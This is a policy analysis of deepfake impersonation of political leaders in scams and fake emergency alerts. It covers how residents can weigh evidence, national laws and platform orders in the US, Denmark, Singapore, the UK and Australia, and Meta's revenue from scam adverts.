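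Attackers have broken into emergency systems. In April 2017 someone set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens late at night, and residents made more than 4,000 calls to the emergency number. In November 2025 a cyberattack disabled CodeRED, a commercial alert service used by many American towns and counties. Residents got no false alert, but their local governments lost one way of sending real ones. Beaty recommends that authorities announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its start, with signed messages in a consistent style, so that people learn what a genuine all-clear looks like. This would also make forgeries easier to spot.

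### Officials who weaken their own signals

All these methods depend on officials using the official channel. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed planned strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a private messaging app, after accidentally adding a journalist to the group. When real officials use Signal for such business, a request to move a conversation to Signal is weaker evidence of an impostor. Singapore's police have promised never to use their new number on WhatsApp or Telegram. If the public had known of a similar promise from the Cabinet Secretary's office, the man who lost S$4.9 million would have had a reason to doubt the first message, which came by WhatsApp.

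Governments also post AI-made material. Beaty writes that official channels have spread AI misinformation in recent wars, sometimes on purpose. In May 2025 the White House's X account shared an AI-made picture of Donald Trump dressed as the pope. Hardly anyone took it for a photograph, but people who are used to seeing invented pictures on an official account can no longer trust that a picture is real because it appears there. A digital signature would not help, since it would correctly show that the government had published the picture.

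### Weaknesses in the mathematics behind signatures

Secure web addresses, call authentication, video credentials and signed alerts all depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards body NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

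They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the signatures on official messages are at risk. If an attacker could forge one, the forgery would be worse than a good deepfake, because every checking tool would confirm it as genuine. There is no known case of this. A government can switch its websites to new algorithms fairly quickly, but cameras and broadcasters' alert equipment will take longer. Until then, a politician could also use the news to claim that a properly signed recording was forged. Calling a known number and following rules about requests would still work, because neither depends on the signatures.

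### A resident checks an evacuation video

Suppose a dam above a valley is failing, and the prime minister records a video telling people to leave before nightfall. By the time a resident sees it in a group chat, the video has lost the credentials that would show where it came from. It doesn't ask for money, so the rule about such requests doesn't help her judge whether it is genuine.

If fake and genuine videos are equally common and 80% of fakes look real, a video that looks real has a 56% chance of being genuine, as in the earlier example. If only 5% of genuine videos reach people with their credentials intact, missing credentials lower that chance only slightly, to 54%.

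She also checks her phone's official alerts and the local radio station. In this example, 90% of phones in the valley receive an alert when an order is genuine, and a mistake or break-in triggers an alert 1% of the time when the video is fake. The station reports a genuine order 95% of the time and wrongly repeats a fake one 5% of the time. All these figures are invented.

| What she finds | Chance that the order is genuine |
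|---|---|
| The video alone, without credentials | 54% |
| A phone alert with the same order | 99% |
| No phone alert, but the radio reports the order | 70% |
| No phone alert, radio not yet checked | 11% |
| No phone alert and nothing on the radio | 0.6% |

With no alert and no radio, the chance is 11%, well above the 2% or so that justified leaving in the earlier evacuation example. She should start packing and turn on the car radio. The chance falls below 2% only when both channels are working and neither carries the order.

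The calculation changes if a check isn't working. If the storm has knocked out most of the masts and only 30% of phones would receive a genuine alert, her silent phone lowers the chance that the order is genuine only from 54% to 46%. Similarly, a government website that doesn't load is no evidence that the order is fake, because so many people try to open it in a genuine emergency.

| Check | In a power cut | When official websites are overloaded |
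|---|---|---|
| Rule about requests | Works from memory | Works |
| Cell broadcast | Works while the phone and the masts have battery or generator power | Works |
| Battery or car radio | Works if the station has a generator | Works |
| Government website | Needs mobile data and a charged phone | Fails |
| Helpline | Needs a working phone network | Works, but callers may jam it |
| Video credentials | Most checking tools need a connection | May work, if the tool runs elsewhere |
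| Police officer or warden at the door | Works | Works |

The helpline is weaker than the table suggests because many people could call at once. If one in ten people in a valley of 20,000 called about the video within an hour or so, the helpline would get 2,000 calls, about as many as Singapore's 1799 line handles in three days. Cell broadcast and radio can reach the whole valley at once.

Two channels also count as separate evidence only if they got their information independently. A radio presenter who has phoned the dam's operator gives the resident much stronger evidence than one who reads out the alert the resident already has on her phone.

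The prime minister can make the message easier to verify by saying in the video that phones in the valley will sound at four o'clock and that the local station is carrying the order. A faker could say the same, but the phones would not sound.

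## Laws and duties on impersonators, platforms and phone companies

Residents can check an evacuation video against their phones and the radio, but governments can also try to stop fakes from reaching them. A law that removes fakes raises the share of messages that are genuine, so a careful receiver has less reason to doubt the next one. Some laws bind the impostors, and others bind the platforms that sell them adverts or the banks and phone companies they depend on. Most of the duties on companies are less than 18 months old or have not started, so few results are available yet.

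### Rules against the impostors

The main American rule is the Government and Business Impersonation Rule, which the FTC finalised in 2024. According to the FTC's summary, it bans posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, or inventing a link with one, "in or affecting commerce". The rule seems to cover a scam advert in which a fake president sells an investment, but probably not the fake video of Marco Rubio talking about Starlink, because nobody was selling anything.

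By mid-2026 the FTC had brought a dozen actions under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of the roughly $3.6 billion that Americans reported losing to government and business impostors in 2024 and 2025 together. The cases the agency names include a scheme that posed as the tax authority, another that used the government's name to sell health insurance, and a debt-relief operation aimed at older people. It does not describe any of the cases it names as using a leader's face or voice.

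Caroline Melear of the R Street Institute argues in Government Executive that suing impostors after the fact does little to reduce the threat or restore trust. She wants platforms to verify advertisers more strictly and the law to hold intermediary phone companies more responsible for the scam calls they pass along.

Some countries have made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) describes a French criminal law that bans spreading AI-generated images or words of a person without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such. Italy added criminal provisions on deepfakes in 2025. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove content within 48 hours of a valid request, but it covers only intimate images, not fake investment adverts that show a prime minister.

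Denmark has tried to use copyright law instead. Its draft would make it illegal to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. The protection would last for 50 years after the person's death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Danish Ministry of Culture's English text of the draft extends the protection to foreigners, so an unauthorised deepfake of Keir Starmer shown to Danes would also be illegal.

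Danish parties agreed on a deepfake law in June 2025. The draft set a start date of 1 July 2026, but the government did not introduce the bill until October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, who has had a photo of herself turned into a video without her consent, hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Cyprus passed a similar law in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that its preamble mentions fraud and impersonation among the risks.

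The Danish proposal would do little to punish impostors. Under the 2025 agreement, people who break the rules face neither a fine nor prison, though ordinary civil law still applies, according to Stones Law's *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes*. The fines are for platforms that fail to remove a fake. The new right would therefore work mainly as a duty on platforms, which are easier to find and collect fines from than most scammers.

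### Singapore's orders to Meta

Singapore has gone furthest in ordering a platform to protect political leaders specifically. Its Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in July 2023, lets a police authority order an online service to take specific measures. The police first used this power on 24 September 2025, when they gave Meta six days to act on Facebook adverts, accounts and pages that impersonated key government office holders. The police had disrupted about 2,000 such adverts, accounts and pages in the year to June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025).

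Singapore's order required Meta to strengthen its facial recognition there, so that it could spot the listed officials' faces, and to prioritise reports from users in the country. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament that the order covers photos and videos of office holders in scam adverts (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*). Scammers had used his own face in the adverts that Group-IB investigated, but those ran on Google, which the order does not bind.

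The police then saw fewer Facebook scams that impersonated the listed officials, but scammers moved on to people who were not on the list. This led to another order on 27 January 2026, which Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) sets out. It extended the protection in stages:

- to the remaining government office holders by 31 January
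- to people the police consider at high risk of impersonation by 28 February
- to notable Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June

This is the only reported effect of any of these platform rules on scams that use leaders' faces, and the evidence for it is weak. The ministry gives no figures for the decrease, and Meta was already tackling impersonation scams around the world, so some of the decrease might have happened without the order. The scammers' move to other faces suggests that the order made a difference, since they would have had little reason to switch if the old faces still worked.

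An order that covers only political leaders could protect trust in official messages without reducing fraud. Scammers may switch to impersonating other people and take just as much money. But fewer people would then see the prime minister in a scam, so his face would be a slightly better sign that a video is genuine.

### Britain's draft code on scam adverts

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 already requires platforms to deal with fraud in users' posts. Its duty on paid adverts has not started, so it does not yet cover Facebook adverts like those that used fake versions of Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer.

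On 10 July 2026 Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Act, published a draft code with nearly 40 measures for the largest social media and search services. Ofcom says no major platform has all of them in place today. It had estimated that scam adverts cost British victims over £200 million a year. The consultation closed on 2 October, and Ofcom promises a final decision by mid-2027 at the latest (*Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation*, 2026). Parliament must then approve the code.

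Several of the measures match what scammers did in the adverts with British politicians:

- Platforms would strengthen account security. Scammers seem to have bought some of the Sunak adverts through hijacked accounts.
- They would check that anyone who advertises financial services has permission to do so, for example by being registered with the Financial Conduct Authority. The authority had no record of KnightPips, the firm that took Kate's £200.
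- They would test their own AI tools for making adverts, so that scammers cannot easily misuse them.
- They would give the police and other trusted bodies a special channel for reporting scam adverts.

The financial check works only if a platform recognises that an advert is selling an investment, and an advert in which a fake prime minister announces a government programme may look like politics or news. The Singapore campaign also hid its scam pages from anyone who seemed to be investigating.

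Some adverts reach a platform through a chain of outside companies that run automated auctions. Ofcom acknowledges that the platform may then not be able to see who the advertiser is or what the advert contains. Ofcom says platforms can still choose which of these companies to deal with and block certain kinds of advert.

### Banks and phone companies

Australia is the only one of these countries to put banks, phone companies and digital platforms under a single law against scams. Under its Scams Prevention Framework, all three must take steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. Each sector has its own regulator, and one free complaints body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, will hear disputes with any of them. This could matter to victims of leader scams, because these scams can start with a Facebook advert,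 continue by phone and end with a bank transfer.

The government named the sectors in an instrument that took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Companies had to join the complaints body by 1 September, but most duties start on 31 March 2027. On 31 August, the Australian Government (2026) issued a further instrument with exceptions for each sector and tests based on Australian users and revenue, which suggests some smaller companies will be exempt.

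Victims will also be able to sue. Draft rules propose automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). The usual first payment to a fake trading site, about US$250, would be well below that limit. Quick refunds could also give victims a better experience of the authorities than the long disputes many face now.

Britain already requires banks to reimburse some people whom scammers trick into transferring money, but the rules have gaps. Scammers who reached Karen, the former police officer in Belfast, through a fake Starmer advert helped her open an account in her own name at the cryptocurrency firm Crypto.com. She then transferred £2,000 to it from her bank, Halifax. Cavaglieri reports that Halifax refused to refund her because the mandatory rules did not cover a transfer to an account she controlled. Halifax told her to contact the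 company that processed the payment, which referred her to Crypto.com. Halifax paid only after Which? intervened and neither of the other firms would take responsibility.

No platform had to contribute to Karen's refund. Cavaglieri notes that Meta and Google have no duty to compensate people scammed through adverts on their platforms. Platforms keep the fee for a scam advert, so they have less financial reason to stop scams than banks that must refund victims.

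### What platforms earn from scam adverts

The best evidence about such fees comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article with others from the prize-winning series. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion adverts with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

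Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain. That threshold minimizes expected harm if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as harmful as keeping a fraudulent one. Scam victims would probably weigh the two errors differently.

Meta charges advertisers more when it suspects fraud but is less than 95% certain. This should make scams less profitable, but Meta also earns more from each suspicious advert it sells. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

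According to the documents, Meta staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam adverts in April 2025 from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. One employee wrote, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta removed the adverts for other reasons. Meta also earned $3.5 billion every six months from a category of adverts with higher legal risk, which included those that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or brand. Staff noted that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

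Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports may overstate the improvement, since people who find that reporting does nothing may stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

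The revenue estimates include illegal gambling and banned medicines as well as scams, and nobody outside Meta can check them. Comparable documents from Google or X are not public. Meta's staff concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, but they did not explain why.

Leader scams make up a tiny part of this income. Buyers spent at most about £34,000 on the Sunak and Starmer adverts that Fenimore Harper found in its two monthly searches. Meta could have refused them at almost no cost. Strict checks on every advertiser would also stop these adverts, but would cost Meta far more because they would turn away other suspicious customers too. Managers limited that cost in the first half of 2025 by telling the team that vetted advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

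Whether a fine changes such a calculation depends on its size. The table gives the largest penalties, according to the FTC, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, Ofcom, Gilbert + Tobin and the Danish Ministry of Culture.

| Rule | Whom it binds | In force in early December 2026 | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Impersonation Rule | Impostors | Yes | $53,088 per violation, plus refunds |
| Danish bill on imitations | Mainly platforms | No | Fines under the EU's law on platforms |
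| Singapore's orders | Meta | Yes | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day an offence continues after conviction |
| UK duty on scam adverts | Largest social media and search services | No | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australian framework | Banks, phone companies, platforms | Mostly not until 31 March 2027 | A$50 million per breach |

If Meta defied Singapore for a full year after a conviction, it would owe S$37.5 million, or about US$29 million. Meta earns that much worldwide in about a day and a half from adverts with clear signs of fraud, though the fine would come from only one small country. The maximum British fine, 10% of revenue, would be about $16 billion, as much as Meta expected to earn worldwide in 2024 from scams and banned goods. Ofcom could impose less, but the possibility of the maximum could change how much a company is willing to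 spend on preventing scams.

The documents also suggest that companies act when they expect regulation. In October 2024, Meta executives presented a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would soon act. Another document records a decision to increase advertiser vetting only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### Enforcement across borders

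Scammers rarely operate where their victims live. Most of the verified advertisers behind the fake Lawrence Wong adverts were individuals in Bulgaria, and the trading platform was registered in Mauritius. Courts in the victims' country can do little about them, even if the names are real. In a Canadian case, scammers hijacked an air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to cheat her friends. An Edmonton police investigator traced C$65,000 of the stolen money to Nigeria but told Reuters that police could do nothing about the accounts there.

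Rules on platforms avoid part of this problem because the companies do business in the country that makes the rule, but the rules' effect stops at the border. Britain's duties apply to services only as they affect users in the United Kingdom. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledges that a fake removed in Denmark may stay visible to people who open the platform from other countries. A Dane's relative in Sweden could then send the clip back to Denmark in a private message.

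If Meta focuses its effort where it fears regulators, scams may move to countries with weaker rules, much as scammers in Singapore moved to unlisted people. Nobody seems to have tested this for scams that impersonate leaders.

A company can also drop its own enforcement project more easily than it can ignore an order with a deadline and a daily fine. In the second half of 2024, a team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

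### Satire, criticism and genuine footage

A rule that removes fakes of politicians may also remove jokes about them. The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of those in power. The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. An imitation of a prime minister ordering a town to evacuate would not be exempt, even if its maker called it a joke.

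Cases in the middle are harder to judge. For example, a comedian might make a realistic video of a finance minister admitting that the banks are about to fail. Some viewers will laugh, but others may believe it and withdraw their savings. A platform has to judge the video's purpose and likely harm, probably within days and without knowing who made it. Under the French offence, the test is instead whether viewers can tell that the clip is artificial. This is easier to judge, but a deadpan parody without a label could break the law even if it is harmless.

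Facial recognition can't identify an advert's purpose, since it detects a leader's face in an opposition party's advert as readily as in a scam. Of the 595 adverts that mentioned Starmer as prime minister in Fenimore Harper's monthly search, 336 were not part of the scam, so a filter that blocked them all would have removed more legitimate adverts than fraudulent ones. The Singapore orders call for measures against scam impersonation only, so Meta still has to judge what each matched advert is selling. The ministry has not published how many legitimate adverts Meta removed by mistake.

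Platforms may remove too few paid adverts, because removing an honest one loses them a customer. They are more likely to remove too many ordinary posts, because removing a user's joke loses them almost no money, while leaving up an illegal fake can bring a fine. The Danish approach covers posts of every kind, so it carries a greater risk to satire than Britain's code for paid adverts. Ofcom has also drafted separate protections for journalism and political debate on the largest platforms, which would give news organisations more say when a platform wants to remove their content.

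Leaders could also use a law against fakes to suppress genuine recordings. When a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol leaked, he could only say publicly that it was made with AI. Under a law like Denmark's, a politician in his position could also report the recording to the platform as an illegal imitation. The platform would have to decide quickly whether it was real, although the best detector that Shykula and colleagues tried on video was wrong about a third of the time. If the platform removed the recording, the politician could cite the removal as proof that it was fake.

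The risk of abuse depends on who issues the orders. In Singapore that authority is part of the police, and its first order protected members of the government. The orders cover scams that impersonate officials, which leaves much less room for abuse than a general ban on fakes of politicians would. A government could still try to stretch such a power to hide embarrassing footage, much as Gabon's authorities censored news sites that had questioned the president's health.

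Some safeguards would reduce the risk of politicians having genuine recordings removed by calling them fake. A law could require a politician who reports a recording to state formally that it is fake, with a penalty for lying, and have an independent body decide disputed cases. Platforms could publish every removal that an official requested, so that journalists could compare the clip with other evidence. These measures would hardly affect the removal of scam adverts, because nobody has a legitimate interest in defending a fake video of a prime minister promoting cryptocurrency.

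### Whether governments measure trust in their own messages

Nearly all these rules aim to reduce losses, and regulators report their results in money or in numbers of scams. The FTC counts refunds. Ofcom estimates victims' losses, and the loss of trust it mentions is in adverts, which hurts honest businesses. Singapore is the exception in its aims, since the ministry justified its first order partly by the need to "uphold trust in our Government and public institutions". But the result it announced in January was a fall in scams, which does not show whether Singaporeans became more willing to believe a genuine video of a minister.

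Governments have occasionally funded research that measures the right thing, which is whether people can tell official messages from fakes. The US Social Security Administration funded a study by DeLiema and colleagues that tested this with its own messages. The study was a single project in 2022, so it can't show changes after a new law or a wave of scams, as a regular survey could.

When Ofcom showed people an advert that falsely used a public figure who has repeatedly said they never do adverts, 23% thought it was genuine and 18% were unsure. Ofcom also found that 43% of British adults online had come across a deepfake in the previous six months, and that 45% of those encounters were in scam adverts. A regulator could track both exposure to fakes and undue mistrust of real messages by repeating such questions and adding genuine government messages to the test.

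Singapore missed a good opportunity to test how removing scams affects trust. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Facebook had to protect some office holders but not others. Researchers could have asked people before and during those months to judge genuine and fake videos of both groups. If belief in genuine videos had risen more for the protected officials, that would have been direct evidence that removing scams restores trust. Australia can still survey its public before most of its anti-scam duties start on 31 March 2027.
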